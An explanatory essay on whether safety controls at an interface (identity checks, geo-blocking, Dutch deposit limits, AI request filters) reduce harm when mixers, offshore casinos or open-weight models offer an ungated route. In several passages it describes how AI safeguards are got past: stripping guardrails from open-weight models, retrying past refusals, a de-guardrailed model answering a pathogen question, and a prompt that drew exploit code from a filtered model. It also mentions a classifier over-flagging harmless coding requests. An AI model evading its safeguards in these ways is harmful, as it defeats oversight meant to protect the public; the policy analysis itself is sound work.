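# Can safety controls at the interface work when the underlying capability is freely available?

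## Interface controls, ungated cores and how their effect is measured

An interface control is a restriction at the point where people reach a service. For example, a website may ask for a passport scan, a betting site may turn away visitors from certain countries, and a chatbot service may block certain requests. The purpose of these controls is obvious when the interface is the only way in, but there is often another way.

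In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a crypto mixer, which pools deposits so that withdrawals are hard to trace back to them. The project's website went offline the same day, but the program that pools the deposits kept running because it is on a blockchain, where nobody can switch it off. Casinos with a Dutch licence must limit monthly deposits, but unlicensed casinos run from abroad can accept unlimited deposits. An AI company can filter out requests for help with hacking, but anyone can download a comparable model, or one some months behind, and run it without a filter.

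The core is what people are after in these cases (the mixing, the betting, the model's abilities). It is ungated when people can use it without going through the control. Determined people will probably go around the control, but probably not everyone is that determined. Whether controlling the interface still reduces harm therefore depends largely on who takes the other route and how much harm they do there.

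### How the controls work

Identity checks, in which a service finds out who someone is before giving access, are known by the banking term KYC, or "know your customer". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced one in 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some functions would require a passport or driving licence, and that the company wanted to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal duties. An outside firm called Persona collects and holds the ID and a selfie, according to Anthropic's support page *Identity verification*. Such a check deters people who don't want their name on record. It also makes a ban harder to evade, since a new email address is no longer enough to regain access. It does little to stop someone who has bad intentions but a clean record, or who uses somebody else's passport.

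Geo-blocking is a cruder control. The site looks up the visitor's internet address in a database that matches addresses to countries, and refuses visitors from blocked countries. Visitors can get around this for a few euros a month with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country. A location block therefore mostly stops people who don't know about VPNs or can't be bothered to use one.

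Gambling regulators add spending rules to the identity check. *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026), a paper from the Dutch regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, describes the main Dutch rule, which dates from October 2024. Once a player aged 24 or over has made net deposits of €700 in a month, the operator should in principle block further deposits until the next month, unless it has grounds to think the player can afford more.

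The typical control on an AI service is a filter on requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes each prompt through classifiers, programs that recognise certain topics. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry among these topics. The service then hands some of the riskier requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, so what a user can get depends on the identity check as well as the filter. People in the field use the word guardrails for both these filters and the refusals that developers train into the model.

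A front end is the website or app through which most people use something that technically works without it. Tornado Cash shows how much a front end can do. To mix 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, a user sends exactly 100 ether to a pool, along with a number computed from a secret that only the user holds. Later the user proves mathematically that they know the secret behind one of the numbers sent to the pool, without revealing which one, and the pool pays 100 ether to a new address. The website handled the secrets and the proofs. Someone without it has to find a copy of the software, run it, and trust that it isn't malicious. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports that big crypto wallets also disabled the front end or put warnings on it, and that use fell steeply although the pools still worked.

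### Cores that a state can pursue, and cores that nobody can recall

The pools are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run as written. The US appeals court decision *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) distinguishes mutable smart contracts, which a person or group manages and can change, from immutable ones, which nobody can change. Making a contract immutable is irreversible. Tornado Cash's developers could change the pool contracts at first, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody, including the developers, could alter or remove the pools.

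The court concluded from this that the sanctions law didn't cover the program. The law covers property, which must be something a person can own, and nobody owns a program if nobody can stop others from using it. Willett observed that even the North Korean hackers the Treasury was targeting could still take their money out. The registry through which relayers signed up, however, could be changed. Many users relied on relayers, third parties who pay the network's fee so that the payment doesn't identify the user.

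Plenty of mixers have no such protection. ChipMixer ran on servers in Germany, and in 2023 the authorities shut it down.

An offshore casino is much more like ChipMixer than like Tornado Cash. It counts as ungated because Dutch deposit rules can't be enforced on its sign-up page, but it still has an operator, servers, a domain name and a way of taking money, and a government can act against any of those. How well the government can do so depends on its powers. iGB Affiliate's *Orange overhaul* reported that the head of the Dutch regulator wanted the authority to shut down illegal casino sites, which the Belgian regulator already had. A site that closes may well reopen under another name, but the state can keep trying, and the operator loses some customers with each attempt.

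A published AI model has nothing comparable to shut, because anyone who has the file of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access levels. Outsiders cannot use some models at all. They can use others through an app, or through an interface that lets other software send requests, and they can download the files of the most open models. A model is closed if people can reach it only through servers that the developer controls or authorises, and open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify it.

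The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a filter that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. The published model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but anyone with the weights can often undo them with further training. Sometimes retrying is enough. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

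Open-weight models still have an interface of a kind, because most people get them from hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues judge that this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Gambling differs in that a government can still target an offshore casino after too many players have moved to it, whereas it's too late to do anything about a model file once too many people have switched to a downloaded copy. Any measure that can still reduce the harm then has to target the people using the model or the other things they need.

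### An accounting of harm

Arguments about these controls tend to run several quantities together. The formula below is this reference's own device for keeping them apart:

Net reduction in harm = s × b × (1 − d × r)

Here s is the share of the harm that passes through the controlled route, and b is the fraction of that harm that the control stops there. The fraction of stopped use that moves to another route, called displacement, is d, and r is the harm per use on the new route relative to the original one. The result is a fraction of the total initial harm.

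Suppose there are 100 units of harm, with s = 0.8 and b = 0.7. Then 80 units pass through the controlled route, and the control stops 56 of them. If d = 0.4, the use behind 22.4 of those 56 units moves elsewhere. With r = 1, that use does as much harm there as before, so the net reduction is 33.6 units, or about 34%. With r = 2, the displaced use does 44.8 units of harm and the net reduction falls to about 11%, and with r = 2.5 there is no net reduction.

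In general, the control increases harm when d × r exceeds 1. The values of s and b change the size of the effect but not its direction. So somebody who thinks a control backfires needs an argument about d and r. If the control is leaky (a low b) or most of the harm happens elsewhere (a low s), that only shows that the control achieves little.

For an unlicensed casino with no deposit checks, r could well be above 1. It should be below 1 for a weaker AI model, at least on tasks where the difference in ability matters. For AI, r also changes over time as open-weight models match capabilities that closed models showed first. AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills in mid-2026, and a filter on a brand-new capability benefits from a low r for about that long.

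Displaced use can also stay inside the controlled system. Dutch deposit limits apply per account, and Kansspelautoriteit's monitoring report *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* found that the number of accounts at licensed sites had risen but the number of players had not, possibly because some people were spreading their gambling across accounts to stay under the limits. This kind of displacement presumably has a lower r than a move to an illegal site.

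Debates about open-weight models often use a related idea, marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing alternatives already make possible. The harm a filter prevents in the formula, net of displacement, is likewise the harm the developer would add by switching the filter off. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and still add a large amount in total. Something similar could happen if each company drops its filter because alternatives are already available, since each unfiltered model would improve the alternatives.

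The formula assumes that everyone the control doesn't stop carries on exactly as before, which is wrong for a mixer. A mixer hides each user among the others. If only one person uses the 100-ether pool, anybody can match the deposit to the withdrawal, and matching gets harder as more people use the pool. When casual users leave, the launderers who stay have fewer people to hide among, so the control may reduce the harm done even by those it doesn't stop. A downloaded AI model doesn't have this weakness, because it works equally well however few people use it.

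### Who leaves matters more than how many

The number of users is easy to count, but it can be a very poor proxy for harm. If 90 casual users do 1 unit of harm each and 10 determined users do 20 units each, the total is 290 units. A control that removes 80% of the casual users and 10% of the determined ones removes 72 casual users and 1 determined user. The number of users falls by 73%, but harm falls by only 92 units (72 + 20), or about 32%.

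This is the composition effect. Some kinds of user leave more readily than others, which changes the mix of those who remain. In the example, the average harm per remaining user rises from 2.9 units to 7.3, although none of them has changed their behaviour. Use does fall by 73%, but entering 0.73 as b in the formula would make the effect look more than twice its true size.

Displacement can be mismeasured in the same way. Suppose that of the 73 people who left, only the determined one finds another route. Displacement is then just over 1% of people but 22% of harm (20 units out of 92). If the new route is as harmful as the old one, the net reduction drops from 32% to 25%. Both b and d therefore have to be fractions of harm for the calculation to be correct. Where researchers can only count people or transactions, the size of the error depends on how unevenly the harm is spread.

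It can be spread very unevenly. Before the Dutch limits came in, 3.9% of accounts at licensed sites lost more than €1,000 a month, and accounts with losses of that size brought in 74% of the operators' revenue, according to Kansspelautoriteit. The made-up example is milder than that, with 10% of users doing 69% of the harm. (Money lost isn't quite the same thing as harm, as some people can afford to lose €1,000, but it is closer than a count of accounts.)

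Gambling regulators can measure channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators, by players or by money. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* gave the regulator's estimates for the second half of 2025, when about 91% of gamblers used only legal providers but only 53% of the money went to those providers. People can accurately cite the first estimate to argue that the licensed system works, or the second to argue that it's failing.

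### What researchers can see

Most of the good data comes from the controlled side. Dutch gambling licensees must store pseudonymised records of play where the regulator can read them, and it can see what each account lost. For illegal sites, the regulator has relied on a market-research panel and on how often people search for the sites' names on Google. Similarly, an AI company can study its own logs, but nobody has logs of what people do with a downloaded model on a private machine. So s × b, the harm a control stops, is usually easier to estimate than d, and much of the disagreement is about d.

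Even on a public blockchain, where anyone can count every deposit and withdrawal, the effect of a control can be measured only partly. Cristodaro and colleagues counted the transactions of the official Tornado Cash contracts on three blockchains, but left out copies of the software that other people had set up. They also could not see swaps that happened off the blockchain or through private channels, and they say the true displacement remains unknown.

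A before-and-after comparison counts every change as an effect of the control, including changes that would have happened anyway. Cristodaro and colleagues had no similar unsanctioned mixer to compare with. In the Netherlands, the gambling tax rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025, three months after the deposit rules took effect, and the tax probably caused some of the changes that followed.

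### Costs to lawful users

The formula counts only harm. The burden a control places on people who were doing nothing wrong should be counted separately, because a control can reduce harm and still not be worth having. Willett noted that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to money laundering, so more than three quarters had no known tie. One of the plaintiffs, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to give money to the Ukrainian war effort without Russian hackers tracing the donation. A Dutch gambler who can easily afford to lose €1,000 may have to hand over income details to do it. The filter on Fable 5 also hinders programmers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company's new classifier flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging.

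## The case that interface controls achieve little

Sceptics think that interface controls mostly burden lawful users. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and defended it with a similar argument: "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." By this reasoning, a ban would deprive law-abiding people of strong encryption while criminals kept using it.

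The six Tornado Cash users who sued the US Treasury had a similar complaint. Hackers kept using the pools after the sanctions, while people who wanted privacy for innocent reasons had to stop or risk breaking the law. Coinbase, a large crypto exchange with its own interest in lighter regulation, paid for the lawsuit.

The AI reporter Tony Peng has made the same argument about open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes Peng in order to disagree. Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would download the files. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led a campaign for open models in 2026, after some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese ones. Nvidia sells the chips that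 people run these models on, so it gains when more people run their own. MacCarthy thinks the campaign is partly why the US government's safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

In gambling, the argument comes mostly from licensed operators. VNLOK, a Dutch trade association that represents them, has argued that stricter rules and higher taxes drive players to illegal sites. Its members have a large financial interest in this argument, because most of their revenue before the deposit limits came from a few players who lost heavily. They could still be right, and illegal sites do take a large share of the money.

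### The argument step by step

The first argument is that motivated people will get around the controls. Someone who needs to launder $50 million will spend an afternoon installing software, and a ransomware gang will try more than one chatbot. If the people who do most of the harm are also the ones who try hardest, a control stops only a small fraction of the harm (a low b in the formula), even if it turns away many users.

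Guarding most models doesn't help if an attacker can use one that is unguarded and capable enough. For open-weight models, MacCarthy reports that removing the guardrails sometimes takes only minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered, though this doesn't show that the answer would have worked. Not every attacker needs the skill to remove guardrails. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person can modify a model and pass the result on to many others.

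The control therefore mostly affects lawful users. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are malicious, and a filter flags 90% of the malicious users and 1% of the others. It flags 90 malicious users and 9,999 lawful ones, so over 99% of those it flags have done nothing wrong. If 80 of the 90 then find another model, the filter has inconvenienced about 1,000 lawful users for each attacker it stopped. This is a fair point about burden, but the ratio doesn't show whether the filter is worth having, because a successful attack may disrupt a hospital for weeks while a false flag may delay a programmer by ten minutes.

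Finally, the control may push people towards something worse. A gambler who hits the deposit limit may move to a casino with no limit, and a programmer tired of false flags may switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. This claim needs much more evidence than the others. Evidence that attackers found another route shows that the control achieved little, but not that it backfired.

### Is one open route really enough?

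This step is weaker than it looks, because a model can be available without being easy to use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) worked out what hardware someone would have needed in early 2025 to run two of the best open-weight models themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even at reduced numerical precision. At about $25,000 each, those chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. Running the model at its original precision took around $300,000 worth of chips. The chips for DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000. By contrast, anyone could try most popular models for free in a chat window.

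These figures overstate the obstacle somewhat. People can rent chips instead of buying them, or pay someone else to host the model, and DeepSeek charged only $1.10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer. But companies that rent out chips or host models can refuse a customer, and small models are weaker. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

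The sceptics are probably right about well-funded attackers, who can run the biggest models, and about tasks that a small model can do. Their case is weaker for people who need a strong model but have little money or skill, because a filter on a free chatbot may well be a real obstacle to them.

MacCarthy makes a broader objection, comparing Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns anyway, along with copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, although determined people still evade all these bans. The gun comparison isn't very good, since a gun is much harder to copy than a file. The other two are better because they often involve files.

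These comparisons can't show how much a partial success is worth when a single attacker could do enormous damage. If 1,000 people would try to start a pandemic given the means, and a control stops 900 of them, the remaining 100 are still a terrible problem. But there would be far fewer attempts, so it would be odd to call the control futile. It would be futile only if nearly everyone who matters got through.

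### Marginal risk

In AI policy, sceptics usually put the argument in terms of marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, describes an early policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, which recommended judging open models against closed models or existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then developed this into a six-step procedure. The steps could be applied, for example, to an open-weight model that might help fraudsters write emails that trick office workers into giving away passwords.

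1. Specify the threat: who would do what with the model, and to whom. Here fraudsters would send each worker an email tailored to their job.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters already write such emails by hand or with closed models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and login codes sent to a phone.
4. Present evidence of the added risk. Do workers receive more of these emails once the model is out, or fall for them more often?
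5. Work out how hard it is to defend against the added risk. If spam filters catch the new emails as well as the old ones, not much needs to change.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Marginal risk can be high or low, though people sometimes use the term to mean that the risk is low. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found it low in some cases, but for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons they found the research insufficient to say how large it was. They also found that people disagreed partly because earlier studies had covered different steps in assessing the risk and made different assumptions. Models were far weaker then, so neither the low estimates nor the gaps in the evidence necessarily apply to current models.

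In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use marginal risk to assess open-weight releases, and warn that individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large total. They make no policy recommendations. According to Tse and colleagues, the same report allows that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights. A release can therefore be defended on the grounds that its benefits justify the added risk, even if its marginal risk is not low.

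The procedure was meant for deciding whether to release weights, but a sceptic can apply it to a filter on a closed model and argue that removing the filter adds no harm if a comparable model is already free to download. In the formula, this holds when everyone the filter stops moves to the free model (d = 1) and does as much harm there (r = 1). Showing that the two models are equally capable supports only r = 1. If half of the harmful use stops because people don't bother to switch, the filter still prevents half of the harm it blocked, even if the free model is just as capable. People who make marginal risk arguments often overlook this and assume that everyone who could use another model would do so.

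### Measuring against the least careful developer

The main reply to the marginal risk argument is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the total risk is 100, and any developer may release a model that adds no more than 5% to the current risk. If each release adds the full 5%, the risk reaches 163 after ten releases and 265 after twenty, without anyone breaking the rule. If the rule instead capped total risk at 5% above the original 100, only the first of these releases would have been allowed.

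A problem also arises when two developers each count the other's model as the alternative. If 100 attackers would readily switch between two unfiltered models and only one developer adds a filter, all 100 will use the other model. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own filter would prevent nothing, yet if both added one, and there were no third model, they could stop all 100. In practice, a closed developer can point to open-weight models, and an open-weight developer can point to closed models whose filters attackers get around. If every developer reasons this way, none of them has to have any controls.

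One solution is to fix the baseline at a certain date, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they decide which capabilities are dangerous. The test in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar comparison for new kinds of weapons, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous model doesn't appear harmless just because a rival recently released a similar one.

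But a fixed baseline doesn't show whether a company's filter still prevents anything today. If every attacker has switched to something else, the filter's usefulness in 2021 doesn't help a programmer it wrongly flags now. The sceptic's calculation is correct for a company whose decisions don't affect what other companies do. If other companies copy its decisions, the calculation leaves out part of the harm of dropping a filter, which also makes it easier for the next company to drop one.

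### What companies say they will do if a rival is careless

All three leading US developers address this issue in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks.

OpenAI has the most explicit clause, which lets it lower its own requirements in an area if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back that up. OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards more protective to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as the framework came out in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI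 (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival constrains OpenAI somewhat if the rival is a closed service with decent filters, but very little if the rival has published its weights, because almost any filter is more protective than one that users can remove. In the second case, almost the only real constraint left is the condition about overall risk, which is itself a marginal risk judgement that OpenAI makes about its own product. Apart from this clause, OpenAI's safety advisers already consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they decide whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient.

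In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind considers other public models as part of its normal decision to release a model. When it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it looks at what those models can do and how well protected they are. If similarly capable models have few protections, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. The passage contains no promise to stay ahead of rivals or to announce when a rival's release affected the decision. It also doesn't address whether misusers would use the other model instead. Google DeepMind doesn't list rivals' models as a consideration when it assesses the danger that a model speeds up AI research or acts against its developers' wishes. This makes sense, because a competitor's careless release doesn't make a company's own model any safer.

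In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptable in absolute terms, whatever other developers did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list by itself.

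Anthropic says it plans to maintain or improve its filters and access controls against chemical and biological weapons regardless. Its retreat concerns more advanced capabilities, for which it does not unconditionally promise to reach the level of safety it recommends. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits, and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must both approve. It also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small, so that readers can at least see how high the total has become.

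Anthropic's specific commitments about competitors mostly favour stricter safety. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no equivalent promise for the case the sceptics have in mind, where one careless competitor has equally capable models.

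These clauses could influence other companies. GovAI, a research organisation, worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that others would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, although it thought honesty about constraints was better than promises a company won't keep. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks good practices spread too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. This is an executive's flattering account of his own company's strategy, but if it is even partly right, a filter can do some good beyond stopping attackers.

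So far, the companies haven't simply lowered their standards to match the least careful one. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Its rivals were not required to do the same. A single pause that is only a few days old is weak evidence, though, and Amodei doesn't want to rely on voluntary restraint. The essay proposes legislation for frontier AI, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. Rules that apply to every frontier developer would make it harder for any of them to use the others as an excuse.

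### One premise, two conclusions

If the sceptics are right that interface controls can't do much once the underlying capability is freely available, one conclusion is to drop or relax the controls. The Tornado Cash plaintiffs wanted the sanctions lifted, and licensed casinos want looser limits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw a cautious version of this conclusion when they treat a rival's unprotected model as a reason for weaker safeguards.

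The other conclusion is to stop the underlying capability from becoming freely available. Tse and colleagues argue that capability tests before release should have a lower threshold for concern for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer loses control over how people use a model once the weights are out. The argument comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models itself, so this view isn't limited to closed developers who would benefit from restricting their competitors. MacCarthy goes further and wants a ban on open-weight models that fail a safety assessment.

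The choice between these conclusions depends largely on timing. Peng has a point about a model that is already on thousands of hard drives, since stricter tests would come too late for that model, though not for the next one. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back, which is a good reason to wait if the marginal risk is uncertain. That reason is weaker if somebody else is about to publish an equally capable model, and the same argument about baselines then applies to releases instead of filters.

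In gambling, people can call for both enforcement against illegal casinos and looser limits on licensed operators, because the state can still act against an illegal casino that has been running for years. Licensed operators have good reason to call for both, since they would gain from each.

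## The case that interface controls reduce harm

People who defend interface controls usually accept that a determined person can get around them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says AI safeguards aim to make harmful use harder, not to eliminate it. This could reduce harm in several ways. Some users give up, and some tools get worse when users leave. The operator can see how people use the service and can withdraw it later, and defenders gain time to prepare. Each effect depends on different conditions, so a control may work well in one way and badly in the others.

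### Structured access

In AI, the idea goes back to a chapter by Toby Shevlane. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use a model in certain ways without giving them a copy. Publishing a model with part of its code missing doesn't work as well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People couldn't use the model until they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

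OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. It ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, and the company allowed some uses (extracting keywords), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case. OpenAI could also watch for violations, block users and change the rules. These rules can loosen as well as tighten: at that time OpenAI didn't want other companies to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but it launched one itself, ChatGPT, in late 2022.

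Shevlane's chapter says developers who set such rules must also prevent copying and modification, because otherwise people can share the system without the restrictions. A developer can do that for its own model, but not for a comparable one that a rival has published. Shevlane didn't claim that the rules would work on something people could get elsewhere.

Advocates now tend to present access controls as one layer among several. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues describe training, filters, monitoring and society's ability to cope as flawed layers that can catch some of each other's failures.

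### Friction

Many people take the easiest route and give up if it is blocked. Interface controls can reduce harm this way only if such people cause a good part of the harm and the remaining routes are noticeably harder.

Ronald Clarke developed situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by removing opportunities for it instead of changing the people who commit it. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) described the usual objection, that physical obstacles only suppress an impulse to offend, which then comes out on another occasion and perhaps in a more harmful form. Criminologists have argued about this for decades, and sceptics raise much the same objection to deposit limits and AI filters.

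Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention projects to see how often crime was displaced rather than prevented. Many of the evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement, making more than 570 checks in total. About 26% of the checks found signs of displacement. About 27% found that crime also fell in places, or among targets, that the project hadn't covered, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One explanation is that offenders don't know how far the new measures reach and overestimate the risk. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved to other places with the amount prevented, and the amount that moved tended to be smaller.

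The meta-analyses in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), which covered larger areas, found no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

The 0.26 can't be used as d in the formula, though, because it is how often evaluators saw any sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* also warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for confident conclusions. Evaluators also miss some displacement, for example when an offender moves to another jurisdiction or takes up online fraud, which is harder to detect.

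Another problem with applying these results to software is that nearly half the checks were for crime moving to another place. Switching to another AI model is more like what criminologists call tactical displacement, where someone commits the same crime by a different method. There is little evidence on this type. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, only 49 checks were for tactical displacement, of which 11 found displacement and six found diffusion.

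The centre says displacement depends mainly on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether there are opportunities nearby. Motivation probably works much the same way online. A bored teenager is more likely to give up than a ransomware gang. Familiarity also matters, since people have to know that an unguarded model exists, find it and get it running.

Software differs from burglary most in opportunity. Each burglar who moves to an unfamiliar neighbourhood has to learn it, but only one person has to remove a model's guardrails, since others can copy the result. Distance hardly matters either, because the same file is available in every country with an internet connection.

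One of the centre's examples is a shop known for selling alcohol to teenagers. When it closes, the teenagers are unlikely to just go to another shop, because most shops refuse them and they may not know which ones don't. If every second shop sold to minors, closing one would do very little. Likewise, an AI filter works well if nearly all the convenient chatbots have one, and less well as unfiltered models become easier to use.

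This research also offers some support for identity checks. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes they might have chosen. However, the forgers could not switch to a bank without the checks in the way that someone can download a tool without safety controls.

The research gives good reason to doubt that displacement is always complete, including in software. But it doesn't reliably predict how large displacement will be when someone else has already done the hard part of switching. Sceptics reply that friction mainly stops the people who do the least harm, and that it shrinks each time somebody makes the alternative easier to use.

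### Loss of scale

Some tools are more useful when more people use them. A cryptocurrency mixer hides launderers less well when casual users leave, and an illegal poker site needs enough players to fill its tables. If a control drives away enough users, it can make such a tool worse even for people who ignore the control.

An online slot machine works without other players, just as a model on someone's own computer works without other users. A hosted open-weight model may depend on other users a little, because a host can keep its prices low if many customers share its expensive chips. If lawful customers left a host that allowed anything, its prices might rise, although a well-funded criminal group could probably still pay them.

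Awkwardly, this benefit comes partly from driving away people with innocent reasons to use a mixer, who make up most of the pool of users that launderers hide among. Sceptics reply that the pool can shrink a lot and still be big enough to hide in.

### Detection

An operator can see how people use its service and can investigate, report or ban them. This helps only if offenders keep using the service, the operator recognises what they are doing in time, and bans are hard to evade.

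Detecting and banning attackers can make an imperfect filter much more useful. Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, could get past the safeguards of AI models about half the time. If each attempt has the same chance of success, that chance is about 6.7%. Now suppose the operator notices one in five failed attempts and permanently bans the attacker. The chance of success within ten attempts falls from 50% to about 25%, with no improvement to the filter itself. If the attacker can open a new account after each ban, most of that gain disappears, which is one reason to combine filters with identity checks.

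Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards partly around this idea. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company tried to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive to develop, and relied on monitoring to shut down the successful ones quickly. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study such attacks. Anthropic admitted that this requirement hurt it with customers, some of whom may well have had good reasons for wanting privacy.

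Friction can work against detection, because a user who is refused may switch to a downloaded model, where the operator can no longer see what they do. A filter that lets through suspicious but harmless questions may reveal more than one that blocks them all, though relying on this is risky when a single answer could be very dangerous. Sceptics reply that careful offenders will use a private copy from the start, so monitoring mostly catches careless offenders. Providers' misuse reports give some idea of how many offenders are careless.

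### Revocability and the June 2026 withdrawal

The operator of a hosted service can restrict it or switch it off after learning more about its risks. This reduces harm if no copies are outside the operator's control, if whoever decides has good reasons, and if attackers have no equally good alternative. The US government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 is a useful case because only some of these conditions held.

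Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive told the Trump administration about this, according to Reddie.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts two conflicting accounts of how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

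On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Checking every user's passport might have let it keep serving Americans, but that would be a heavy burden for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

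The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. It most likely used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it immediately needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory plausible, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law didn't clearly cover it.

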